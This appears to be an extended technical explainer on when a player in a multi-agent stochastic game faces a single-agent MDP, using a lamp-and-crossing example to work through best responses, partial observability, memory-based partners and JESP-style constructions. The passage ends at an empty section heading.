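# When One Player in a Multi-Agent Game Faces a Single-Agent Markov Decision Process

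## The models involved and a small example

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science, studies programs that improve by trial and error. Both fields apply when several decision-makers act over time in a shared environment, such as cars at a junction or bidders in a series of auctions. Textbook reinforcement learning has only one decision-maker, in an environment that follows fixed probabilities. This single-agent problem is far easier than a game because it has a best answer that standard algorithms can find.

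One shortcut is to fix the behaviour of every player but one, treat those players as part of the environment, and solve the remaining player's problem with a single-agent algorithm. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, describes running a single-agent algorithm for each player as the most widely used reduction in practice. Whether the shortcut is exact or wrong depends on what the fixed players react to and how much of the situation the remaining player can see.

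### One decision-maker

The standard single-agent model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the agent sees a state s, picks an action a, collects a reward R(s, a) and moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A distribution b₀ over starting states and a discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, complete the model. The discount multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

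A policy π is a rule for picking actions, and its value function V^π(s) is the discounted total that the agent can expect when it starts in s and follows π. Write V(s) for the highest value any policy can reach from s. This optimal value satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

In words, the value of a state is the reward for the best action now plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. The equation has exactly one solution, even though V appears on both sides. If a guess at V is wrong by at most d in every state, putting it into the right-hand side gives a result that is wrong by at most γd. Repeating this converges to the true V from any starting guess. With γ = 0.9, twenty-two rounds cut the error to less than a tenth of its original size.

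Once the agent has V, it only needs to pick, in each state, an action that attains the maximum. Neyman's *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games* proves the classical result behind this, which goes back to the statistician David Blackwell. In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, some policy that looks only at the current state and never randomises is optimal from every starting state. Reducing a game to an MDP is appealing largely because this theorem lets the player ignore almost all other policies.

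### Several players and a lamp

A stochastic game, which computer scientists often call a Markov game, is an MDP with more than one player. All players see the state s and act simultaneously. The state and their joint action (a₁, …, aₙ) determine the probability of the next state, T(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ), and each player i has its own reward function Rᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ). The state is global, meaning that s and the joint action are enough to determine the distribution of the next state and the rewards.

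In the lamp game, two drivers meet repeatedly at a narrow crossing, and each driver chooses Go or Wait at every step. A lamp beside the crossing shows colour A or B. It changes colour after any step in which at least one driver goes, and otherwise stays the same.

| First driver | Second driver | Payoff to first | Payoff to second | Lamp afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Go | −4 | −4 | flips |
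| Go | Wait | 1 | 0 | flips |
| Wait | Go | 0 | 1 | flips |
| Wait | Wait | 0 | 0 | stays |

The discount is 0.9, and the first colour is equally likely to be A or B. The colour is the whole global state, but the payoff table is the same under A and B, so a driver has a reason to watch the lamp only if the other driver's choices depend on it. The usual partner in the examples is the lamp reader, who goes at A and waits at B.

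The lamp reader's rule is a stationary policy, meaning it picks actions, possibly at random, from the current state alone and never changes. Farina (2024), in *Markov (aka stochastic) games*, distinguishes such policies from two other kinds. A driver who goes on every even-numbered step uses the time as well as the state, which Farina calls Markovian but not stationary. A driver who goes whenever the other driver waited last time uses the history of play. All three drivers may be "fixed" in the sense that they never revise their rules, but only the lamp reader's policy is stationary.

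In a game, the value of a policy depends on the other players' policies. Suppose that both drivers are lamp readers. At A both go, each loses 4, and the lamp flips to B. At B both wait and the lamp stays at B, so they earn 0 from then on. Each driver's value is therefore 0 from B and −4 + 0.9 × 0 = −4 from A, an average of −2 over the two starting colours. If the other driver always waits instead, a lamp reader earns 1 whenever the lamp shows A. So "the best policy" has no meaning until we specify what the other players do.

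Given the other players' policies, a best response for player i is a policy that earns i at least as much against them as any other policy, including policies with memory. If every player's policy is a best response to the others, the policies form a Nash equilibrium. In one equilibrium of the lamp game, both drivers ignore the lamp and go with probability 1/5 at every step. Against such a partner, going earns 4/5 × 1 − 1/5 × 4 = 0 on average and waiting earns 0. Every policy therefore earns 0 on average, so neither driver can gain by changing.

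### Where the model came from

Stochastic games are older than MDPs. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in *Stochastic Games* (1953), and Solan and Vieille (2015), in a retrospective also called *Stochastic games*, describe his model as the first general dynamic model of a game. It was narrower than the definition above, with two players whose interests were exactly opposed, finitely many states, and a nonzero chance of play ending at each step (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Stochastic game*). Shapley proved that such a game has a value, an amount that one player can guarantee and the other can prevent the first from exceeding, and that both players can do this with stationary policies.

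The chance of ending has the same effect as a discount. A driver in the lamp game can read the factor 0.9 as a one-in-ten chance, after every step, that the drivers never meet again, which gives ten meetings on average. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games*, a later paper in *Management Science*, covers play that never stops and notes that the game reduces to a Markov decision process when one player is a dummy. This is the simplest case of the reduction because the other player has no influence.

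In 1964 A. M. Fink and M. Takahashi extended the existence result to any finite number of players with any payoffs, showing that every discounted stochastic game with finitely many states and actions has a Nash equilibrium in stationary policies. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang, 2021) describes their work as concurrent, and their papers appeared in the same issue of a Hiroshima University journal.

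The proof in Farina's lecture notes shows why the reduction to a single-agent problem matters to game theory. It starts from any set of stationary policies and computes, for every player, state and action, how much the player would gain by taking that action once and then returning to its policy. It then shifts some probability towards the actions that would bring a gain. This adjustment is a continuous map from sets of policies to sets of policies, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one set unchanged. Under those policies, no player gains from a single deviation.

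That does not yet establish an equilibrium, because a player might still gain from a long deviation that uses memory. But when the others follow stationary policies, player i faces an MDP on the same states. Having no profitable single deviation means that the value of player i's policy satisfies the Bellman optimality equation of that MDP. The policy is therefore optimal in the MDP, and no deviation of any kind earns more.

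Reinforcement learning researchers took up the model three decades later, in Michael Littman's *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994). Littman pointed out that an MDP can represent other agents only as parts of the environment, with fixed behaviour. Littman's alternative for two opposed players, minimax-Q, replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation with the best result a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does.

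The test was a toy soccer game on a four-by-five grid. Littman trained some players with minimax-Q and others with Q-learning, an ordinary single-agent algorithm, then froze each player and used Q-learning to train a challenger against it. The frozen Q-learning players won no games against their challengers, while the minimax-Q players won 35.0% and 37.5% of theirs. Littman attributes this to Q-learning's search for policies that never randomise, since every such attack in this game has a perfect defence.

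The challenger's opponent no longer changed, so the single-agent algorithm suited it. This is the situation this report covers. Littman called the model a Markov game and mentioned "stochastic game" as another name. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman recalls learning later that the other name was better known, and that some convergence results for the model dated from 1953, before the invention of MDPs in 1957. Littman then reverses the original view: "MDPs are a restriction of Markov/stochastic games!"

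### Seeing less than the whole state

So far every player has seen the global state. In most real situations a player sees only part of it, or sees it unreliably. An observation channel is the rule, possibly noisy, that turns the global state into what one player sees. We write it as Z(o | s′, a), the probability that the player observes o after action a leads to state s′. An MDP whose agent sees the state only through such a channel is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. We treat a payoff as observed only if the channel's output includes it.

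The agent in a POMDP can no longer base its choices on the state. It has its history instead: all its observations and actions so far. Histories grow without limit, but the agent can compress them into a belief state, the probability distribution over hidden states given everything it has seen and done. After action a and observation o, the old belief b becomes

b′(s′) ∝ Z(o | s′, a) Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

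The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, before the agent accounts for the observation. Multiplying by Z then gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and ∝ means that the agent rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Take a driver whose dirty windscreen shows the lamp's true colour with probability 0.85, and let the other driver always wait. Before the first look, A and B are equally likely. The driver sees A, and the belief in A rises to 0.85. The driver waits, so the lamp stays as it is, and sees A again. The belief becomes 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.970. Now the driver goes. The lamp must flip, so before any new look the driver is 97% sure of B, and a reading of B lifts that to about 99.5%. One number has carried the whole record. (The knowledge earns this driver nothing, since a partner who always waits gives no reason to care about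 the colour.)

That compression loses nothing the agent needs to act optimally. If the agent treats its belief as the state, the POMDP becomes an ordinary MDP, and an optimal policy for this new MDP is optimal for the original problem. Garrido-Merchán traces the result to work by Karl Åström in 1965. The new MDP has infinitely many states, however, because a belief about the two-colour lamp can be any number between 0 and 1.

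The most general model is the partially observable stochastic game, in which each player has its own observation channel. Each player's policy depends only on its own past observations and actions, and no player sees another's history. The noise in the channels may be correlated, as when fog reduces visibility for two drivers at once. The simpler models are special cases. The model is a stochastic game if every player sees the global state, a POMDP if there is only one player, and an MDP if that one player sees the state.

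With a second player of this kind, a belief about the global state may no longer be enough. Suppose the other driver also has a dirty windscreen and goes only after reading A twice in a row. Even if the first driver knew the lamp's colour, they would not know what this partner was about to do, because that depends on readings only the partner has seen. The first driver needs a joint distribution over the colour and the partner's last two readings. If the partner's choices also depend on guesses about the first driver, the first driver must form beliefs about the partner's beliefs, and so on without end. Garrido-Merchán notes that no finite summary of the past is sufficient in general.

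### The question

When the policies of all players but one are fixed, the remaining player may face an MDP whose states are its own observations. This requires that any two histories ending in the same observation oₜ and the same action aₜ give the same probabilities for the next observation and the reward. If an earlier event still changes those probabilities, the observation is not a state, and Blackwell's guarantee about simple policies no longer covers policies that depend only on the current observation.

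The condition holds for a driver who sees the lamp clearly and shares the crossing with the lamp reader. The driver can tell from the colour what the partner will do. The colour and the driver's own action together determine both the payoff and the next colour, so earlier meetings give no further information about either.

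## Building the single-agent problem when the other players are fixed and memoryless

The driver still faces a single-agent problem if the partner acts randomly at a given colour. If the partner goes at A nine times in ten, the driver cannot predict any one meeting, but the probability stays the same, and an MDP allows random outcomes as long as their probabilities are fixed. The driver can average over the partner's actions at each colour and treat the averages as the rules of the environment. This gives the induced MDP, whose optimal policies are the driver's best responses.

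### Averaging over the other players

Call the remaining player i. Write a₋ᵢ for the actions that everyone else takes at one step, and π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) for the probability that they take them in state s. When the others randomise independently, this is the product of their separate probabilities, which is the form Garrido-Merchán uses. The induced MDP keeps the game's states, starting distribution and discount, and its only actions are player i's. Its transition probabilities and rewards are averages, with both sums running over a₋ᵢ:

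Tᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

rᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) Rᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

For this to be an MDP, Tᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) must be a probability distribution over next states s′ for every s and aᵢ. Its values are nonnegative because each is a sum of products of probabilities. They also add up to 1. For each fixed a₋ᵢ, the game's transition probabilities T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) sum to 1 over s′, which leaves the sum of π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) over a₋ᵢ, and this is also 1. The new rewards are weighted averages of the old ones, so they stay within the same bounds.

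The reduction theorem applies to discounted games with finitely many states and actions. If the other players follow stationary policies and player i sees the state, the optimal policies of the induced MDP are exactly player i's best responses. Garrido-Merchán states this equivalence as a proposition. At least one of these best responses is stationary and deterministic, as Zhu and Lin (2025) prove in *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games*. They require a best response to do at least as well as every other policy from every starting state.

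### Why the optimal policies are the best responses

Suppose player i follows any policy, even one that remembers every state and everyone's past actions, and takes action aᵢ in state s. The other players choose a₋ᵢ with probability π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s), and because all players move at once, their choice is independent of player i's. The next state is therefore s′ with probability Tᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ), and the expected reward is rᵢ(s, aᵢ), regardless of the earlier history. Applying this at each step shows that a stationary policy gives every sequence of states and player i's actions the same probability in the game as in the induced MDP, and has the same expected return in both.

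It remains to show that memory cannot help. Let V be the solution of the Bellman equation for the induced MDP. For every action a, V(s) is at least rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ Tᵢ(s′ | s, a) V(s′). Write Rₜ for player i's reward at step t and E for an expected value. Then at every step of the game, whatever player i does and remembers,

E[ Rₜ + γ V(sₜ₊₁) | everything up to step t ] ≤ V(sₜ)

Average both sides over everything that could have happened by step t, multiply by γᵗ, and add up the inequalities for steps 0 to k. From step 1 on, each term γᵗ E[V(sₜ)] appears once on each side and cancels. What remains is

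E[ R₀ + γR₁ + … + γᵏRₖ ] + γᵏ⁺¹ E[V(sₖ₊₁)] ≤ V(s₀)

V is bounded, so the last term on the left goes to zero as k grows, and no policy of any kind earns more than V(s₀). Neyman uses this cancellation to prove Blackwell's theorem for MDPs, and it carries over to the game because the other players' behaviour enters only through Tᵢ and rᵢ.

Player i can reach the bound by taking, in each state, an action that attains the maximum in the Bellman equation. Every inequality above then becomes an equality, so this policy gives player i exactly V(s₀) from every starting state s₀. The policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. Randomising could not improve on it, because a random choice earns a weighted average of what the individual actions earn, and that average never exceeds what the best action earns.

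So a policy is optimal in the induced MDP exactly when it is a best response in the game, since both mean that it earns V(s) from every starting state s. Many policies can meet this condition. For example, every policy is a best response against the partner who goes with probability 1/5 at every step.

### The lamp game against the lamp reader

Against the lamp reader the averages have a single term at each colour, since the partner certainly goes at A and certainly waits at B. At A, going costs the driver 4 and waiting costs nothing, and the lamp flips to B either way because the partner moves. At B, going earns 1 and flips the lamp to A, while waiting earns 0 and leaves it at B. The Bellman equation is therefore

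V(A) = max( −4 + 0.9 V(B), 0.9 V(B) ) = 0.9 V(B)

V(B) = max( 1 + 0.9 V(A), 0.9 V(B) )

Suppose going is the better action at B. Then V(B) = 1 + 0.81 V(B), so V(B) = 1/0.19 ≈ 5.263 and V(A) ≈ 4.737. Waiting at B would be worth 0.9 × 5.263 ≈ 4.737, which is less, so going is better at B, as supposed. The driver's best response is to wait at A and go at B. This policy earns 1 at every second meeting, and its value averaged over the two starting colours is exactly 5.

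The driver has infinitely many policies, but the theorem guarantees that at least one stationary deterministic policy is a best response. With two colours and two actions there are only four such policies, so we can also check the answer more crudely by comparing all four.

| Driver's policy | Value from A | Value from B |
|---|---|---|
| Wait at A, go at B | 4.737 | 5.263 |
| Always wait | 0 | 0 |
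| Go at A, wait at B | −4 | 0 |
| Always go | −16.316 | −13.684 |

The table's third row shows how far each of the two lamp readers from the previous section is from a best response. *Paths to Equilibrium in Games* (Yongacoglu, Pavel and colleagues, 2024) measures this by the largest shortfall over all starting states, which is zero exactly when the policy is a best response. A lamp reader facing another lamp reader falls short by 8.737 starting from A and by 5.263 starting from B, so the measure is 8.737.

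### What each condition contributes

The proof relied on four facts: player i sees the state before acting, the other players' action probabilities depend only on that state, those probabilities stay the same from step to step, and they do not change with player i's policy. Small changes to the lamp game show what goes wrong without each of these.

Suppose a cover hides the lamp. The driver can no longer follow the best response, which waits at one colour and goes at the other. The values 4.737 and 5.263 are still upper bounds for the driver, because the cancellation holds for a player with any amount of information, but there is no guarantee that an available policy reaches them.

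Now the lamp is uncovered, and the partner goes whenever the driver waited at the last meeting. With the lamp at A, going earns the driver 1 if the driver went last time and −4 if the driver waited. So r(A, Go) has no single value unless the state also records the driver's last action.

A partner may also change rules partway, for example by going at A for the first fifty meetings and at B from then on. Each meeting has a well-defined averaged kernel, but the kernel changes at the fifty-first, so one Bellman equation over the two colours cannot describe both periods. A driver who keeps waiting at A and going at B collides at most once after the switch, and then both drivers wait at A forever. If the driver knew when the switch would happen, the state could include the meeting number as well as the colour. A partner who changes because they are learning has no switch date set in advance.

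The odds must not depend on the driver's policy, a requirement that is easy to miss because it holds in most games and usually goes unstated. Suppose a partner inspects the driver's program beforehand, always waits if the program always goes, and always goes otherwise. A driver whose program always waits faces a partner who always goes, and in the MDP induced by that partner, waiting is optimal and worth 0. Yet a program that always goes would earn 1 at every meeting, or 10 in total. Going at B is worth 1 or −4 depending on what the program does at A, so the state alone does not determine the odds. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) treats such environments as a separate class, in which standard value-learning methods may never settle on the best policy.

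### What the players can do without

Nothing in these conditions requires the other players to see the state. Let a partner see only a noisy signal o of the current state, with probability Z(o | s), and choose an action a from the signal with probability π(a | o). Seen from outside, the partner's odds in state s are

Σₒ Z(o | s) π(a | o)

This depends only on s, so it can serve as the partner's policy in the averages. Müller and Montúfar (2021), in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs*, call it the effective policy. They use it for a single agent that only partly observes the state, but the formula also applies to a partner.

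If the partner is a lamp reader who misreads the colour one time in ten, independently at every meeting, their effective policy is to go with probability 0.9 at A and 0.1 at B. The driver's expected payoff from going is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 at B and 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 at A. When the driver waits, the lamp flips only if the partner goes.

| Colour | Driver's action | Expected payoff | Chance that B comes next | Value of the action |
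|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Go | −3.5 | 1 | −1.238 |
| A | Wait | 0 | 0.9 | 2.238 |
| B | Go | 0.5 | 0 | 2.514 |
| B | Wait | 0 | 0.9 | 2.238 |

The last column comes from solving V(A) = 0.9 (0.9 V(B) + 0.1 V(A)) and V(B) = 0.5 + 0.9 V(A), which gives V(B) ≈ 2.514 and V(A) ≈ 2.238. The best response is still to wait at A and go at B, but it is worth less than half as much as before. Most of the loss comes from collisions at B, which halve the expected payoff of going and would alone bring V(B) down to 2.632. The rest comes from meetings at A where the partner misreads the lamp and waits, so nobody goes and the driver's turn at B comes later. If the partner misread the lamp one time in five, going at B would earn 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 on average, and the driver could do no better than wait forever.

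The averaging works because the chance of a misreading depends only on the current colour. If a smear on the partner's windscreen lasted for a week, the driver would expect more collisions after one at B, and would again have a reason to remember the past.

The driver does not need to see the partner's actions either. Given the colour, last week's moves do not affect today's, so the driver has no need for a record of them. A driver who knows the partner's odds can compute the induced MDP in advance. A driver who does not know the odds can estimate the MDP from colours, own actions and payoffs, as a single-agent learning algorithm would. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games* (2021) studies agents that do not even know that other agents exist. When the others' policies do not use the history, the environment is stationary from one agent's point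 of view, and a best response that ignores the history always exists.

Finally, the others need not act independently of one another. Zhu and Lin assume that agents are independent, and Garrido-Merchán's formula multiplies the others' probabilities together, but the proof used only their joint probability π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) and the fact that they draw their actions independently of player i's. With a third car at the crossing, suppose going earns the first driver 1 if both others wait and −4 if either of them goes, and each of the others goes 15% of the time whatever the colour. If they decide separately, both wait with probability 0.85² = 0.7225, and going earns 0.7225 − 4 × 0.2775 ≈ −0.39. If they follow one private radio signal and always move together, both wait with probability 0.85, and going earns 0.85 − 4 × 0.15 = 0.25. Each of the other drivers goes equally often in both cases, but the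 first driver's best response changes from always waiting to always going.

This situation arises in coarse correlated equilibria, where a device draws an action for every player and no player gains by deciding in advance to ignore the device. In *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026), the device draws a new joint action at every visit to a state. If player i ignores the device, the other players' joint action again has distribution π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s), which comes from summing the device's distribution over the action drawn for player i. Player i's problem is therefore an induced MDP.

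A new signal must be drawn at every step, and player i must not see it before acting. If all players instead share a single random draw for a whole episode, as in *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (2025), the others' early moves can reveal what they will do later. A driver who could overhear the radio would wait when the others go and go when they wait, earning 0.85 per meeting instead of 0.25. That driver's state consists of the colour and the signal.

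### Where the result stops

Averaging the reward discards everything about it except its mean. This doesn't affect a player who maximises expected return, since the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, but it misleads a player who cares about risk. Ma and Yu (2018), in *State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, give a single-agent example with a small warehouse. Ordering two units for the empty warehouse earns −8, 0 or 8 depending on demand, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. In the averaged model the reward is always 0, so using it to estimate the chance of a large loss gives the wrong answer. Ma and Yu fix this by making the last transition and its reward part of the state, which preserves the full distribution of returns but makes the problem larger.

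In the lamp game, going at B against the partner who misreads one time in ten earns 1 with probability 0.9 and −4 with probability 0.1, so its reward in the induced MDP is the expected payoff, 0.5. One standard way to model risk aversion is to replace the expected payoff u with the loss (1/τ) log E[exp(−τu)], where a larger τ means more caution. With τ = 1, going at B has a loss of about 1.76 and waiting has a loss of 0. Considering that one meeting alone, a driver with τ = 1 therefore waits, although going is optimal in the induced MDP. The driver prefers going when τ is below about 0.3 and waiting when it is above.

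An induced MDP merges the partner's randomness with the environment's, so it would lose information even if it kept the full distribution of rewards. Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026) argue for keeping the two sources separate in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. In their model, a player can be cautious about what opponents do and relaxed about chance events, because opponents' strategies may change and the environment's probabilities do not. Such a player cannot separate the two sources once averaging has combined them in Tᵢ.

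The proof also depends on the discount. For a player maximizing long-run average reward, γ = 1, so the leftover term γᵏ⁺¹ E[V(sₖ₊₁)] no longer vanishes and applying the Bellman equation no longer shrinks errors. Definitions of the long-run average can also disagree. Neyman describes a player who uses an early coin toss to decide in which stretches of play to earn 1 and in which to earn 0, with each stretch far longer than all the earlier ones together. The expected payoff is 1/2 at every late step, but in any single run the running average repeatedly falls towards 0. Averaging the expected payoffs therefore gives 1/2, while taking the lower limit of each run's average gives 0.

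Neyman uses a different argument to show that a deterministic stationary policy is still optimal under both definitions. The discounted value of any such policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Two such ratios are equal either for every γ or for only finitely many values of γ, and there are only finitely many policies to compare. So one policy is best for every γ close enough to 1, and a further argument shows that it also has the highest long-run average. In the lamp game against the lamp reader, waiting at A and going at B is best for every γ. Its value from B, multiplied by 1 − γ to convert the total to a per-step figure, is 1/(1 + γ). This is 0.526 at γ = 0.9 and tends to 1/2, the average payoff per meeting, as γ approaches 1.

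A best response need not be part of an equilibrium. The lamp reader and a driver who waits at A and goes at B form one, since each policy is the best reply to the other. If the partner instead tosses a fair coin at every meeting, going earns the driver 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, so the driver's best response is always to wait. This pair is not an equilibrium, because the partner could double their own earnings by always going. In some games, a best response belongs to no equilibrium. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, the only equilibrium has both players choosing heads half the time. Against an opponent who shows heads 51% of the time, however, the matching player's best response is to choose heads every time.

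A high value against one partner also does not protect the player against others. In a two-state game with opposed interests, Garrido-Merchán calculates that one player earns 6.711 against a particular fixed opponent, 1.974 more than the player could guarantee against an opponent who replied as well as possible. The gap is wider in the lamp game, where the driver who waits at A and goes at B earns an average of 5 against the lamp reader, but the most a driver can guarantee against every partner is 0, by always waiting. Against a partner who always goes, the policy of waiting at A and going at B leads to a collision at every visit to B and is worth −21.05 from B and −18.95 from A.

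## Enlarging the state when fixed players have memory or an unknown type

When a partner reacts to more than the lamp colour, the driver can repair the model by adding to the state whatever else the partner reacts to. If the driver can see or work out this information, the model becomes an ordinary MDP with more states. If not, it becomes a POMDP, and the driver has to act on beliefs about the information it can't see.

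### Clocks, windows and controllers

Zhu and Lin take the whole record of play, plus the current state, as the state of a new MDP. This works against every fixed policy that depends only on past states and actions, because the record determines the probabilities of the other players' actions, and we can average over those actions as before. It also handles policies that depend on time, because the length of the record gives the step number. But the record grows at every step, so the player never visits the same state twice and the Bellman equation has infinitely many unknowns. A practical enlargement keeps only the part of the record that the other players use.

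If a fixed player's policy depends on time, the state must include the clock. Against the earlier partner, who switches from going at A to going at B after fifty meetings, a driver who knows when the switch happens needs 51 × 2 = 102 states, for 51 clock values and two colours, since one clock value can cover all meetings from the fifty-first on. After the switch, the values of the two colours swap, so A is worth 5.263 and B is worth 4.737. The driver can work backwards from these values. At meeting 50, going at B is worth 1 + 0.9 × 5.263 = 5.737, and waiting at A is worth 0.9 × 4.737 = 4.263.

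At meeting 49 with the lamp at B, the partner is certain to wait, but waiting is also better for the driver. Going is worth 1 + 0.9 × 4.263 = 4.837, while waiting is worth 0.9 × 5.737 = 5.163. If both drivers wait, the lamp stays at B, and the driver can go at meeting 50 and again at meeting 51, when the new rule has the partner waiting at A. At every earlier meeting, the old rule of waiting at A and going at B is still optimal. A driver who applied the right rule for each period, without the clock in the state, would go at meeting 49 when the lamp is at B and get the lower value.

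Now suppose that the others look back at the last K steps. Zhu and Lin call such a policy a K-memory strategy. It picks actions, possibly at random, from the current state s and a window h that holds the states and joint actions of the last K steps, or of fewer near the start of play. The enlarged state is the pair (h, s). When player i takes aᵢ and the others take a₋ᵢ, the window gains the step (s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) and drops its oldest entry if it is full. For that new window h′,

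Tᵢ(h′, s′ | h, s, aᵢ) = π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | h, s) T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

and the probability of every other window is zero. The reward is the same average as before, with π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | h, s) as the weights.

The proof from the previous section applies with (h, s) in place of s. So some best response to K-memory opponents is a deterministic K-memory policy, and no policy with a longer memory does better. If the opponents have windows of different lengths, the player needs a window only as long as the longest. Zhu and Lin also prove that for every finite K there is a Nash equilibrium in K-memory policies. Extra memory can add better equilibria. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate, the only stationary equilibrium is for both to defect forever. If each player starts by cooperating and then copies the other's last move, they cooperate throughout,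 and this is also an equilibrium if they are patient enough.

The price is the number of states. With |S| states and |A| joint actions, a window of up to K steps gives

|S| × (1 + m + m² + … + mᴷ), where m = |S| × |A|

The lamp game has m = 2 × 4 = 8, so there are 18 states for K = 1, 146 for K = 2 and about 2.5 billion for K = 10. Many of these never occur, because the lamp follows a deterministic rule and so the current colour and the past moves determine all the earlier colours. That leaves 10 states for K = 1, 42 for K = 2 and about 2.8 million for K = 10.

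Often far fewer are enough. The partner who repeats the driver's previous move reacts to one bit, and neither the payoffs nor the partner's choices depend on the colour. The driver's own last action can therefore replace the lamp as the state. After a Go, the partner will go, so the driver should wait. After a Wait, the partner will wait, so the driver should go:

V(waited) = 1 + 0.9 V(went)

V(went) = 0.9 V(waited)

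These equations are the same as those for B and A against the lamp reader, so the solutions are again 5.263 and 4.737. Going twice in a row would be worth −4 + 0.9 × 4.737 = 0.263 at the second meeting, far less than the 4.737 from waiting. If the partner treats the first meeting as though the driver had just waited, the driver earns 5.263 from the start under either colour.

For some simple partners, no fixed window of recent meetings is long enough to predict what they will do. One example is a partner who waits until the driver has gone twice, however far apart, and then goes at every later meeting. If the driver goes once and then both wait for K meetings, a window of the last K meetings looks the same as if the driver had never gone, but the partner will respond differently to the driver's next Go. A count of the driver's Gos, capped at two, is enough to predict this partner's moves.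 The driver should go at the first two meetings and wait at every later one, which earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9.

This partner is a finite-state controller, a machine with a finite set of internal nodes. The function ψ gives the action for each node, and the function η gives the next node from the current node and the latest observation. If player i knows the controller and can track its current node, player i faces an MDP whose state is the pair of global state and node. Here the driver can track the node by remembering their own moves.

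### When the other player's memory is private

A driver cannot keep track of the partner's node if it depends on things only the partner has seen. For example, the partner with a dirty windscreen goes only after reading A twice in a row. Suppose the partner's readings are right 85% of the time and the driver sees the lamp perfectly. If the lamp shows A at the first meeting, the driver can safely go, because the partner has had only one reading. If the driver waits instead and the lamp stays at A, then by the second meeting the partner has read A twice with probability 0.85² = 0.7225, and going would earn 0.2775 − 4 × 0.7225 ≈ −2.61 on average.

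Researchers studying teams of robots with private sensors worked out a general way to build a POMDP that includes the partner's memory. A 2003 algorithm called JESP (Joint Equilibrium-based Search for Policies) improves one agent's policy at a time while holding the others fixed. The improving agent faces a POMDP whose hidden state is the global state plus the observation histories of all the others. The hidden state can leave out the others' past actions if they never randomise, because an agent with a deterministic policy can infer its own past actions from its observations, as Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011) point out in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*. The number of histories still grows exponentially. The partner with the dirty windscreen has 1,024 possible histories after ten readings, and this growth is why JESP handles only games of fixed length.

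Controllers remove that growth. You, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *Solving infinite-horizon Dec-POMDPs using Finite State Controllers within JESP*, replace the others' histories with the nodes of their controllers and call the result Inf-JESP. The partner in the example needs only three nodes: the last reading was B, the last reading was A but the one before was not, or the last two readings were A. Player i's hidden state becomes e = (s, n, oᵢ), where s is the global state, n lists the others' nodes, and oᵢ is player i's own latest observation. With O for the joint observation probabilities, the new state has probability

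Tₑ(s′, n′, oᵢ′ | s, n, oᵢ, aᵢ) = T(s′ | s, aᵢ, ψ(n)) × Σ η(n′ | n, o₋ᵢ′) O(oᵢ′, o₋ᵢ′ | s′, aᵢ, ψ(n))

where the sum runs over the others' new observations o₋ᵢ′. The formula follows the order of events. The others act according to their nodes, the global state moves, everyone receives an observation, and each controller steps to its next node. Player i's reward is simply the game's reward for the state s and the joint action (aᵢ, ψ(n)).

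The hidden state includes player i's own observation because a POMDP requires the probability of an observation to depend only on the new state and the action. Suppose the driver goes and then observes whether there was a collision. That depends on the partner's node before the move, which the new colour and node may not determine. Including the observation in the state guarantees that the requirement holds. The shorter state (s, n) is enough if the driver's observation depends only on the new global state and the driver's own action, with noise that is independent of the others' noise.

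You and colleagues developed the construction for teams with a common reward, but its transition formula doesn't depend on the reward being shared, and they suggest using the construction for games and for robots that work with people. A player needs the others' controllers and either a model or a simulator of the game. *Monte-Carlo Search for an Equilibrium in Dec-POMDPs* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) samples the POMDP by looking up the others' actions, passing the joint action to the simulator, and updating the others' controller nodes from the observations it returns. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (You, Schutz and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the controllers are deterministic and the game has no randomness after the start, the player's POMDP is also deterministic, so the player is uncertain only about where play began.

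One test in the 2021 experiments had two agents listen for a tiger behind one of two doors and decide which to open. Inf-JESP computed a best response for each agent in turn until neither improved. From a single random start, the final pair of controllers earned −35.47 on average, while the best of 100 starts earned 13.44, close to the best known value of 13.45. Many of the single runs had settled on controllers that were best responses to each other but did the task badly.

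### A partner drawn once from a pool

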